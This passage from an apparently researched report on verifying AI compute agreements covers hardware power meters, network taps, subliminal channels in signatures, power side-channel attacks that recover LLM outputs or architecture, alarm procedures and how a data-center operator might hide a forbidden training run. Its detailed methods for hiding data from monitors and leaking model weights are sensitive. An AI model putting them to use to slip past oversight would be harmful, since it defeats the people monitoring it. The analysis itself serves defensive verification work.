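Simmons found a flaw in this arrangement. In 1978, the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would need signatures that the Americans couldn't forge, and Simmons realized that those signatures could carry a second message. He called this a subliminal channel.

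The channel exists because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has a vast number of valid signatures. A rigged device can keep drawing random numbers until the last ten bits of the signature match the information it is leaking, which takes about 1,000 attempts. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,024 silos. The host sees only a harmless message with a valid signature.

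A rack meter that did this every second would leak about 108 kilobytes a day. All 626 meters together would take about 20 years to leak a compressed model of 0.5 TB, so the operator's weights are fairly safe. Passwords and details of a training method are much smaller and could leak much faster, though a meter would first need access to them. The operator can close this channel by requiring a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

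The last digits of a reading can hide a message too. The operator can compare the inspectorate's meter with its own, but two good meters can disagree by 1%, so the operator can't confirm digits finer than that. Rounding each rack reading to the nearest 400 watts removes most of the digits the operator can't confirm. Training would still be obvious, because it makes the power draw of a rack's 32 accelerators rise and fall by about 6.7 kilowatts.

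### Electronics that neither side can fully check

These remedies work only if the meter's chip does what its designers claim. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent decades looking for the ideal, a processor that both sides could examine and trust. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) explains that a host may supply the equipment, but the inspector then has to authenticate it. Authenticating it becomes harder as components become more complex, and the processor is likely to be the most complex part.

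Cankaya judges that thirty years of such work have failed at anything more complicated than extremely simple chips. One reason is that sabotage can be almost undetectable. Researchers have altered a chip's behavior by changing only how impurities are distributed in the silicon, a change that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Simple devices have done better. Cankaya gives the example of CIVET, which analyzes radiation data from a nuclear warhead on hardware that both sides can inspect and tells the inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

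Random selection also helps. The inspectorate could deliver ten identical meters for each position and let the operator choose one to install and three to take apart. If five of the ten contained a hidden transmitter, the operator would have a 92% chance of taking apart at least one of them. Its engineers would still have to recognize the transmitter, and the method would not reveal a flaw that nobody knows how to find.

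### Letting only fingerprints out

Cankaya's design, published as a working draft, does without a shared chip. Each side trusts only its own electronics, and the parts that both have to trust are passive ones, mainly pieces of glass that they can examine under a microscope. For a network tap, the process has four steps:

1. The inspectorate's tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them out on a single fiber. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Both sides note when each hash arrives instead.
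2. A splitter on that fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator has its own recording of the traffic, so it recalculates the hashes and confirms every outgoing bit.
3. The tap could still hide a signal in the timing or color of its light. The operator therefore receives the hashes and sends them on with its own laser, in batches or at random intervals.
4. Now the inspectorate has to worry that the operator changed the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the tap for comparison.

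An ordinary hash uses no random number, so the same data always gives the same result and Simmons's subliminal channel is impossible. If the operator disables the tap, the hashes stop arriving and the inspectorate notices.

Sampled data still goes to an isolated room in the operator's building for checking. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, made by different manufacturers and supplied by the operator, the inspectorate and a third party. Each cluster reruns the declared work separately. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and again both sides see every bit of it.

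The clusters need fast accelerators for the reruns, and nobody can fully trust those either, so a small, simple computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer the operator declared. Even a tampered accelerator then can't return the expected answer without doing the calculation.

If the rerun gives a different answer, inspectors have to investigate whether the declaration is false or something broke. A disagreement between the clusters also needs investigation. Each deliberate fault could leak one bit to the inspectorate, so the parties would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. Because the room holds model weights and customers' data, its walls and cables have to leak even less than the hall's. The room may need only three racks, which makes strict guarding affordable.

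*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, describes the device at the data center's outside links in more detail. Some numbers in network messages must be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack the connection. An operator could hide data in those numbers to smuggle it out. The device therefore overwrites them, a defense called an active warden that goes back to a 1984 paper by Simmons.

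But whoever chose the new numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's machine picks a random number and sends the other side a hash of it. After both hashes have been exchanged, the two sides reveal their numbers and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because the hash commits each side to its number before it sees the other's.

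The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If a rerun doesn't reproduce an answer exactly, inspectors have to accept small differences, and the operator can encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token, or about 40 megabits a second for a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. At the same rate per accelerator, the example hall could leak 2 megabits a second, enough to send out the compressed 0.5 TB model in 23 days.

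Exact reruns would stop this leak. Cankaya argues that they are possible if the operator records the hardware, the model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. The evidence so far includes a proof of concept on a 4-billion-parameter model.

Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation of their device at about 39 megabits a second, and they think a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months. Other researchers have built active wardens for 100-gigabit links. The paper and the working draft have the same lead author, so their agreement is not independent support for the approach.

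### Live readings, alarms or stored recordings

The power meters could send out everything they measure, only an alarm, or nothing until the next visit. A fourth option, taken from the network taps, is to store the readings in the hall and send out only hashes.

| Method | Data leaving the hall | Secrecy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live readings | 7.6 GB a day | Inspectors see every change in power | Inspectors notice a failure within seconds |
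| Alarms and status messages | A few kilobytes a day | Very good | Inspectors can't tell whether the software missed something |
| Recordings for the next visit | Nothing | Good until the visit | A loss may go unnoticed for weeks |
| Stored readings, live hashes | 29 MB a day | Good | Nobody can alter the readings later, but the operator could destroy them |

Giving inspectors only alarms, without the underlying readings, suits sensors that should normally detect nothing. Cankaya proposes this for instruments that monitor for suspicious radio signals or sound. It is less suitable for recognizing training, because inspectors need the readings to investigate an alarm and to search past data again when someone finds a better detector. Inspectors also can't tell whether a silent instrument has detected nothing or failed, unless it regularly confirms that it is working.

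Stored recordings keep more evidence but leave it in the operator's building. The operator can refuse to hand it over, as Iran did with recordings from the IAEA's cameras. Live readings avoid that problem and shorten the detection delay, but they depend on a link that the operator can cut while claiming a fault. Even with live readings, the meters would need local storage to cover real outages. This storage is cheap because 30 days of signed readings from the whole hall come to about 230 GB, which fits on one drive.

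Sending one hash per meter every minute gives most of the benefit of both. Each hash covers 240 readings, and once the inspectorate has it, the operator can't change any of them unnoticed. A computer in a sealed cabinet could run the training detector on the stored readings and send out a signed result every day. Inspectors would look at the readings only after an alarm or in a random check. A second copy of the readings in another cabinet would protect against accidental loss, and the agreement should treat a missing recording as a failed check. This looks like the best arrangement for the example hall if both sides can accept the software in the cabinet.

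### What power readings give away

Operators have some reason to fear detailed power data. The most alarming result comes from Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*. They held an electromagnetic probe against a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, while it ran a language model with a billion parameters. Their software was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 sensitive words the model was generating. For words it had not learned, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, it ranked the right one among its first 100 guesses 67% of the time. It could also reconstruct the general meaning of users' prompts.

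The conditions were very favorable, though. One small processor served one user, the keyword was always the second one in the reply, and the researchers recorded about 500 million samples a second. A rack meter that takes four readings a second is 125 million times slower. Cankaya and colleagues assume that an accelerator serving customers produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a rack's 32 accelerators would produce about 16,000 tokens between readings, and each reading would average the power used to produce them all.

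Stealing a model's weights is harder still. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who compares many power recordings with what each possible weight would produce. With noise-free measurements, the attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a standard encryption key, 5,000 to make a working copy of a simple eight-layer image-recognition model, and 20,000 to copy an 11-layer model. For a 21-layer model, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million. These models are tiny by current standards, and the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of layers.

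A model's design is easier to find out than its weights. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that recognized model families and variants from fast power recordings of GPUs, including rented ones. Slower data can also reveal a model's design. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used the power and temperature readings that GPUs make available to ordinary users to work out details of publicly available models, such as their layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer). Such sensors update tens of times a second, according to Gargiulo and Kulp. A low sampling rate therefore doesn't guarantee secrecy when the sensor measures a single chip.

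| Measurement | Readings a second | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a Raspberry Pi's processor | 500 million | Words from the answers, the gist of prompts |
| Current probe on one accelerator | 10 million, or 256 times fewer with little loss | Whether the chip was training |
| A GPU's own sensors | Tens at most | Layers and attention heads of public models |
| Simulated meter for a whole data center | 2 | Whether a large training run was under way |

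The table suggests that inspectors don't need the kind of data that operators have most reason to protect. Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second on a facility meter are enough to recognize training, at least in simulation. None of these studies measured what such a meter would reveal about a model's design, but some of it can be calculated. If the hall completes one iteration a second at 40% utilization, each iteration takes 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At six operations per parameter for each token,

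parameters × tokens per iteration = 4 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 6 ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁷.

A trillion parameters and 670,000 tokens would fit this, and so would 100 billion parameters and 6.7 million tokens, because the meter gives only the product of parameters and tokens.

The operator also needs assurance that the meter doesn't secretly keep its faster readings, because every electricity meter samples thousands of times a second before it averages. One safeguard is to read the meter's unencrypted output. Another is to put a simple electrical filter between the current transformer and the meter to block changes faster than a few thousand cycles a second. Both sides can inspect the filter's parts. The filter has to come before the meter converts the signal into numbers. Kimpson's probe had no such filter, so changes faster than about 100,000 cycles a second appeared in the recordings as slower ones.

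Coarse readings still show when a run starts and stops, how often it crashes, and how busy a company's service is at each hour. The operator would have to declare some of this anyway. Customer demand is more sensitive, since a competitor or an investor could profit from knowing it early. Keeping the readings in the sealed cabinet and releasing only the detector's result would protect that information too.

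## Alarms, breakdowns and missing records

A signed reading can show that something unusual happened in the hall, but people have to decide whether the cause was a forbidden run, a permitted job or a broken meter. They have to decide quickly, because the example run takes only 29 days.

### From an alarm to a report

An alarm alone is weak evidence of a violation. Kimpson's signature check can't distinguish training from other undeclared work, and it flagged a run that trained nothing because it discarded every update. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't mean the state has broken the agreement. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to depart from it.

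This is one possible procedure for the example hall:

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the instrument works | 1 hour | Duty officer |
| Compare it with other instruments | 1 day | Analyst |
| Ask the operator to explain | 2 days | Analyst's supervisor |
| Send inspectors at short notice | 2 days to arrive, 3 days on site | Head of inspections |
| Report non-compliance | 2 days | Head of the inspectorate |

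The limits add up to about ten days. If the alarm comes on day 14, the latest the detection goal allows, the run would finish 15 days later. Once the ten days had passed, the other parties would have about five days to respond before the run finished.

The duty officer checks the instrument's status messages and the condition of its housing. The analyst then checks whether the rack meters still add up to the distribution meter's total, whether traffic between racks rose at the same time, and whether the operator had reported a repair. These checks should resolve most alarms. If they don't, the operator has to name the job that caused the alarm and supply the data that the network tap hashed, so that inspectors can rerun a sample.

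Asking the operator also warns it, and it could stop the run and switch the machines to permitted work before inspectors arrive. If two instruments agree, inspectors should therefore set out when the question is sent. They would probably arrive too late to see the run, but they could examine the seals, the stored readings in the sealed cabinet and any changes to the cabling.

Nuclear practice is slowest at the last step. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Reporting this to the UN Security Council required a second vote, which the board put off three times, according to ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The board approved the referral on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution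 reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The two votes were 454 days apart, long enough for the example hall to finish 15 forbidden runs. The Security Council may still do nothing, since Russia and China voted against the referral and can each veto a binding decision.

An AI agreement could avoid much of this delay by letting the head of the inspectorate send the findings to every party without a vote. The parties would still argue about what to do, but each could respond on its own. But one official could then accuse a state on weak evidence, so the head's report should stick to what the instruments recorded, what the inspectors found and what the operator failed to explain.

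### Twenty-seven thousand alarms a day

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one accelerator. If every accelerator in the hall had its own monitor with the same rate, the hall would produce

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day.

The goal is one a year, so this is about ten million times too many.

The estimate is based on one alarm from one device. If false alarms arrive at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with between about 700 and 150,000 a day across the hall, and other chips may behave differently. The alarm also came while the accelerator was idle, whereas most accelerators in a commercial hall are busy. The calculation shows only that inspectors could not follow up every alarm from every chip.

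Grouping alarms by rack quickly reduces the number of false alarms the inspectorate must act on. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds, the accelerators raise them independently, and the inspectorate acts only when several of the 32 accelerators in a rack are in alarm at once. The last two columns show how much the operator could train in the worst case, where the other accelerators in each rack raise no false alarms.

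| Accelerators that must be in alarm together | False alarms in the hall | Accelerators that could train unnoticed | Length of the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 a day | None | – |
| 2 | 270 a day | 313 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 1.3 a day | 626 | 15 months |
| 4 | 1.4 a year | 939 | 10 months |

Requiring four alarms nearly meets the goal, but in the worst case it lets the operator train on three accelerators in every rack and finish within a year. This plan would fail at the assumed rate of false alarms, because with three accelerators constantly in alarm, each of the roughly 79 false alarms a day from the other 29 would trigger the rule. But the only recorded false alarm came from an idle accelerator, and busy ones may raise far fewer, so inspectors shouldn't count on false alarms to expose the training. The training accelerators would also have to exchange results between racks,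 which the network taps might detect.

Persistence rules filter out brief alarms. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look unusual. Rules that differed from this by a few seconds, from two of three windows to all five of five, still caught every episode of hidden training, with at most two false alarms during inference and four during idle time. The recordings are too short to show which rule produces the fewest false alarms.

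Adding up the alarm time over a whole day works much better. At 2.7 false alarms of ten seconds each, an accelerator spends 27 seconds a day in alarm. If the inspectorate acts only when alarm time exceeds 1% of the day, or 14.4 minutes, it would act by mistake only if the same accelerator had 86 false alarms in one day, which is practically impossible. The rule delays detection by up to a day and lets the operator train for 14 minutes a day on each accelerator. At that rate, the forbidden run would take about eight years.

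The weakest point in these calculations is the assumption that false alarms are independent. A software update can change the work on every accelerator at once, and a hot day can change how they all draw power. Kimpson found signs of such drift even on one chip. The monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% in a recording made the next day. If something similar happened throughout the hall, the daily total might not help, because every accelerator could exceed it together. An analyst should treat 10,000 simultaneous alarms as one event with one likely cause, and ask the operator about it once. The operator would also have to announce software updates and let inspectors record the new version first. Otherwise, it could start a forbidden run during an update and blame the update for the alarms.

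Checking different kinds of instrument against each other helps with faults that affect only one of them. Suppose an alarm counts only when a power monitor and a network monitor both raise it. If each independently raises a false alarm on 5% of days, both do so on 0.25% of days, or about once a year. But if each independently detects a forbidden run on 90% of days, both detect it on only 81%, and a disguise that always hides the run from one monitor prevents any alarm from counting.

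The inspectorate can use both rules. An alarm from either instrument would start the first two steps of the procedure, and alarms from both would justify a visit. Across 100 halls, responding to either instrument would give analysts about ten false alarms a day, which a small office could handle. The goal of one false alarm a year would then apply to the alarms that lead to a visit.

### Faults that nobody can attribute

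An operator that breaks a meter on purpose will say that the meter failed. This is hard to refute because meters do fail, and proving sabotage requires proving intent. Governments that want to stay on good terms with the operator can accept the explanation. The inspectorate then has a gap in its record and no finding, and must either make an accusation it can't prove or let the matter go. Honest operators also face a problem when a meter fails, because they can't prove that the fault was genuine.

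With a fault budget, the parties agree in advance how much missing data they will tolerate and what happens above that amount, whatever the cause, so they don't have to argue about intent. Suppose a rack meter fails once in 20 years on average. The hall's 626 meters would then have about 31 failures a year. The chance of more than 45 would be under 1%, so 46 failures would justify a closer look.

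The budget also has to limit the time without data, because a few long failures could hide more than many short ones. The forbidden run uses 313 racks for 29 days, or about 9,100 rack-days. If the budget were 90 rack-days a year, the gaps could hide at most 1% of that run. That allows one rack to go unmonitored for three months, or the whole hall for about seven hours.

Duplicate sensors make it easier to stay within the budget. If each of two sensors is out of action 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, both are out together for about half a minute a year, provided their failures are independent. The sensors should therefore have separate power supplies, cable routes and manufacturers. Losing both at once would then be strong evidence of a common cause, such as a fire, which inspectors can usually confirm, or an operator cutting the cables.

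Some outages should also trigger a visit automatically, so that nobody has to vote on or justify it. If the agreed limit is 12 hours without data from a hall, and each of 100 halls exceeds it twice a year, inspectors would spend 920 days a year in the field at 4.6 days per visit, or about 6% of the IAEA's total for 2023. If only the outside link failed, inspectors would collect the locally stored readings, and the record would have no gap.

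The strictest rule would ban computing on any rack that isn't producing monitoring data. When a rack's instruments failed, the operator would have to switch the rack off within an hour, and the distribution meter would show whether the load had fallen by the expected 40 kilowatts. The operator would lose computing time and could not use the fault to compute unobserved. The rule would also let the inspectorate use a faulty meter to shut down a company, so the inspectorate should have to pay for the lost time when its own equipment caused the failure.

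### Iran, from stored recordings to no access

The nuclear deal that Iran and six world powers reached in 2015 gave the IAEA more instruments than its ordinary safeguards agreement with Iran did. When Iran stopped honoring the deal on February 23, 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed to leave the equipment running. According to the June 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, inspectors serviced the equipment every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The IAEA could use them only if Iran returned to the deal.

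The first gap came in June 2021, when an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. Iran did not let inspectors install replacements until December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. The agency concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about the production of rotor tubes and bellows, two key parts. IAEA (2022) reported that in January 2022 inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj, removed the cameras and installed new ones in a workshop at Isfahan.

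On June 8, 2022, Iran told the agency to remove the extra equipment. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, described the order as retaliation for a censure by the IAEA's board. Over three days, inspectors removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and stored everything on site under seal. About 40 other cameras were unaffected because the ordinary safeguards agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The 27 cameras were installed under measures that Iran regarded as voluntary. An AI agreement should therefore require the monitoring instruments in its binding text.

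The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could bridge an interruption of no more than three or four weeks. By September, 12 weeks had passed. According to the September 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, recovery would require Iran to hand over all its records and the agency to confirm that they were consistent, apply extra inspection measures, and check that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all this succeeded, the IAEA expected considerable difficulty matching Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water to the stocks it had known about in February 2021.

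In March 2023 Iran agreed to allow more monitoring, and inspectors put some equipment back that spring. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports limited progress, all of it between March and June 2023. That September, Iran barred several experienced inspectors. The safeguards agreement permits this, but the IAEA said the decision seriously affected its work.

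Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. Inspectors later returned to many of the undamaged sites, but new attacks on February 28, 2026, stopped the work again, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the Bushehr power plant was the only place the IAEA had inspected in the previous quarter.

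| Subject | Last reliable knowledge | What renewed access could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg on June 13, 2025, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg | Inspectors could measure what is left, but buried or destroyed material would complicate the count |
| Centrifuges | The stock in February 2021 | Records and recordings would help, but doubts would remain |
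| Parts made at Karaj between June and December 2021 | None | Inspectors could check Iran's figures only against indirect evidence |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | None, as the attacks began on the day of the planned first inspection | Inspectors would make a first baseline record |

The uranium is the most urgent item because, by the IAEA's measure, it would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. It is also the easiest to check if Iran cooperates. Much depends on the first visit to the Isfahan plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the IAEA's latest proposal, a gradual return of its inspectors.

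North Korea ended monitoring more abruptly. In December 2002 it broke the IAEA's seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors returned in 2007. In April 2009 North Korea ordered the inspectors to remove their seals and cameras and leave, and less than six weeks later it tested its second nuclear bomb. In both cases other governments knew at once that monitoring had ended, but they didn't stop the program.

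### Restoring the baseline record after a gap

Inspectors who return to a server hall after a gap can't simply switch the instruments back on. The old baseline record may no longer describe the hall, and the operator has had time alone with the equipment. A restoration could go like this:

1. The operator switches off the accelerators, and inspectors confirm this at the power meters. They seal the doors, exits and cable ducts so that no machines or drives can leave.
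2. Inspectors replace the meters, cameras and taps, and take the old ones away for examination. They test the new meters with the 500-kilowatt heater.
3. They repeat the first visit's count of machines, spares, power feeds and cables. The operator has to explain every difference from the old record.
4. They collect records that the operator doesn't control, such as the utility's billing data, the internet provider's traffic totals and any hashes that reached the inspectorate before the gap.
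5. The operator lists the large files in storage, and inspectors record their hashes. Inspectors then wipe the memory and disks of the accelerator groups, which removes any paused run still stored there.
6. Inspectors witness new reference recordings of the declared work, and the hall restarts.

This might take ten days. The hall would lose about $3.9 million each day it was idle, based on Cankaya's estimate of an accelerator's earnings, so inspectors should reopen it group by group. The two sides would also sign a new baseline record that gives the dates of the gap, because the old record can't cover that period.

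The new record is good evidence from the day of the restart onward, but it reveals little about the gap. If the utility's data show almost no electricity use during the gap, they rule out a large run. If they show normal use, the hall may have been serving customers or training. The operator can offer its own logs and files, and inspectors can rerun a sample. Faking that much declared work would take a lot of computing, but the operator could have done that computing later or in another hall. Hashes that the inspectorate received at the time would expose this, but they are missing for any gap in the tap's record.

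Nuclear material leaves investigators more evidence. Iran demolished most of a uranium plant at Varamin in 2004, but samples inspectors took there in 2020 still contained particles of processed uranium. In 2024, the IAEA worked out that uranium was missing from the accounts of laboratory experiments Iran carried out between 1995 and 2000. Cleaning up can succeed, though, and the agency saw no point in returning to another site, Lavisan-Shian, after Iran leveled it.

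Computation leaves behind no particles and no shortfall in material. The operator can delete its logs and checkpoints and keep the finished model on a drive somewhere else. If inspectors found the model, they might be able to estimate how much computing its training took, but they couldn't tell from the file when or where the operator trained it. The wipe in step 5 also wouldn't erase a copy kept elsewhere, and with no working tap the operator could have copied the checkpoint out in 19 minutes.

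Inspectors can calculate the most computing the hall could have done during a gap. At 40% utilization it delivers 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so in ten days it could have done about a third of the forbidden run. The agreement could count all of that against the operator's limit unless the operator can prove it used the hall for something else. This would discourage deliberate breakdowns, but it would also punish honest operators for real ones, so it should apply only above the fault budget. The rule also stops working after 29 days, because the hall could then have finished a whole run, and no inspection inside the hall can rule that out.

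## Testing the whole set of instruments against a run that pauses

No inspectorate has yet faced a secret training run, so the only way to judge the instruments together is to work through what an operator might try. In this test, the example hall has all of them: seals on the cabinets, ducts and meter housings, 50 cameras, a signed power meter on every rack feed, and a network tap on each of the 39 groups of 256 accelerators. A computer in a sealed cabinet analyzes the readings and sends out a signed result once a day. The operator has declared that it uses the hall only to answer customers' requests.

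| What the operator tries | What would notice | Delay | Share of the run done by then | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full run that stops for visits | Rack meters and network taps | 1 day | 3.5% | Strong |
| A year-long run mixed into declared inference | Network taps, perhaps rack meters | 1 to 14 days | Up to 4% | Moderate until inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work |
| A run during a complete sensor outage | The missing data | 2.5 days | 9% | Strong for the gap, weak for what ran in it |
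| A run at an undeclared site | Nothing in the hall | No limit | All of it | None |

### Four attempts at the same run

An operator gains almost nothing by pausing a run for visits once instruments record the days in between. During the run, the power of all 313 racks rises and falls together, and the groups exchange gradients through the taps. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the power detector rarely missed an undisguised run, so the first daily result should already contain an alarm. The operator would also have no permitted work that matches the hashes from the taps. The pauses would be evidence too, because the power rhythm and the traffic would stop just before each announced visit and resume just after it, and there is no reason for customer demand to follow the inspection schedule.

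The evidence is much weaker if the operator has declared permitted training in the hall. Power and traffic then look normal for training, so inspectors have to rerun the start of each declared run to check that it didn't continue the previous one, which might take a week or more.

A patient operator could keep 92% of the hall on customers' requests and train on the other 790 accelerators for a year. Rack meters would probably detect the run if those accelerators sat together, but might miss it if they were spread thinly over the whole hall. The taps are more dependable here. Three groups hold only 768 accelerators, so the run would need at least four and would have to send gradients between them. For a trillion-parameter model whose groups exchanged results only once every 500 iterations, this traffic would average about 300 megabytes a second. Text requests and answers for a group of 256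 accelerators need about 5 megabytes a second.

A smaller model or compressed gradients would narrow that difference. Loading a new model also produces a burst of traffic, so inspectors would have to rule out innocent causes and rerun a sample of the declared work before accusing anyone. That could take most of the 14-day detection goal, but the run is so slow that little of it would be finished by then.

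A partial outage doesn't help the operator much, because the other instruments still record the run. If every instrument fails at once, the limits suggested earlier trigger a visit after 12 hours without data, and inspectors arrive within another two days. The operator would then have to do the remaining 91% of the run with the instruments working or arrange more outages. If it kept to the seven hours of outages a year that the fault budget allows for the whole hall, the run would take about a century. The main danger is a gap that lasts for weeks because the operator won't let inspectors repair the equipment, as happened at Karaj in Iran. The utility's bills might still show that the hall used 9.7 gigawatt-hours in that time, but they wouldn't show what it used the electricity for.

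None of these instruments can observe a run at an undeclared site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, puts undeclared hardware "fully outside" its scope, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task. Instruments in declared halls can still make a hidden site harder to supply, since gate cameras and the count of spares would expose an operator that moved many accelerators out. Reruns might also reveal the finished model if the operator later used it in a declared hall, but only after the training was over.

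In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how large a hidden site could be. Satellite images reliably show data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-class accelerators, because large cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth that size has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one a hundredth that size fits into a 12-meter container. An image classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The example hall is just above 10 megawatts. A site with a tenth of its accelerators would be well below that and could finish the forbidden run in about 290 days.

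These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators. They add that the 10-megawatt line comes from a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Sales records help limit the problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and much of the rest is probably traceable too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 halls like the example.

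### How much of the run is finished before anyone knows

For a declared hall, the calculation is simple:

share of the run completed = delay ÷ 29 days, up to 100%.

The delay depends mostly on how inspectors get the data. The table assumes that the operator starts immediately after a collection and that analysis takes a day. The last column adds the ten days that the alarm procedure can take before the other parties receive a report.

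| How inspectors get the readings | Longest delay | Done at discovery | Done when the parties receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 day | 3.5% | 38% |
| Collected weekly | 8 days | 28% | 62% |
| Collected every two weeks | 15 days | 52% | 86% |
| Collected every 30 days | 31 days | 100% | 100% |

If inspectors collect the recordings monthly, the operator doesn't need to pause at all. It can start the run when they leave and finish on day 29, the day before they return. If the seals and signatures are intact, the recordings will prove that the run took place and the inspectorate can report a clear violation, but the operator will still have the model. Inspectors would find the run about half done on average if it started on a random day, but the operator chooses the day.

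Even with live data, there is little time to respond in a larger hall. With 100,000 accelerators, a one-day delay lets the operator complete 35% of the run. A ten-day procedure would be useless, so the agreement would need a faster response, such as switching off the suspicious racks as soon as two instruments agree. Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring tools that can also enforce the rules. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would protect operators from abuse but slow the response.

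### Why the odds don't simply multiply

If several instruments detect the run with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If a power detector catches 87% of disguised runs within a day, as in the simulation, and a network meter catches 90%, which is a guess, the two together would miss 1.3% of those runs (0.13 × 0.10).

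This is correct only if a run that gets past the power detector is no more likely than any other to get past the network meter. An operator will look for a method that defeats both. A disguise might weaken the power rhythm and the traffic together, or one person with access to a sealed duct might alter two sensors. If there is a 10% chance that the operator has found such a method, the combined miss rate becomes

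0.10 + 0.90 × 0.013 ≈ 11%.

Adding a third instrument with the same weakness and a 90% detection rate would lower this only to about 10%.

Repeated readings from one instrument raise the same problem. The most effective disguise in the simulation hid 73% of the five-minute windows. If the 288 windows in a day were independent, the chance of hiding in all of them would be 0.73²⁸⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, but 13% of the disguised runs went undetected for a day.

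One reason is that a single flagged window isn't enough for an alarm, since permitted work produces about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues kept a running total of the evidence and also tried counting the flags. If the windows were independent, the alarm would need a threshold of ten flags in a day to keep false alarms to one in a thousand day-long records.

| Windows flagged | Flags in a day | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
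|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, the average for this disguise | 78 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 7% | 20 | Practically 100% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 6 | 99.7% | 7% |
| 1%, permitted work | 3 | 94% | 0.08% |

Requiring ten flags greatly affects a run that the detector flags in 2% of windows, but it would hardly affect one flagged in 27%. The other reason is that few runs are average. Each run keeps much the same rhythm all day, and some rhythms are far easier to follow than others. The detector flagged the hardest runs in only 1–7% of their windows, and 15 of the 200 runs in 2% or less. Another window from the same run therefore adds much less than the formula suggests. With the running total, 25 of the 200 runs would probably never have set off an alarm.

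Counting flags for longer might catch some of these runs. In 14 days, permitted work would produce about 40 flags and a run at the 2% level about 81. That is a clear difference if false alarms in a real hall are as independent as the simulated ones. They may not be, because a permitted job running in the background for weeks could keep adding flags.

### More visits, or inspectors who stay

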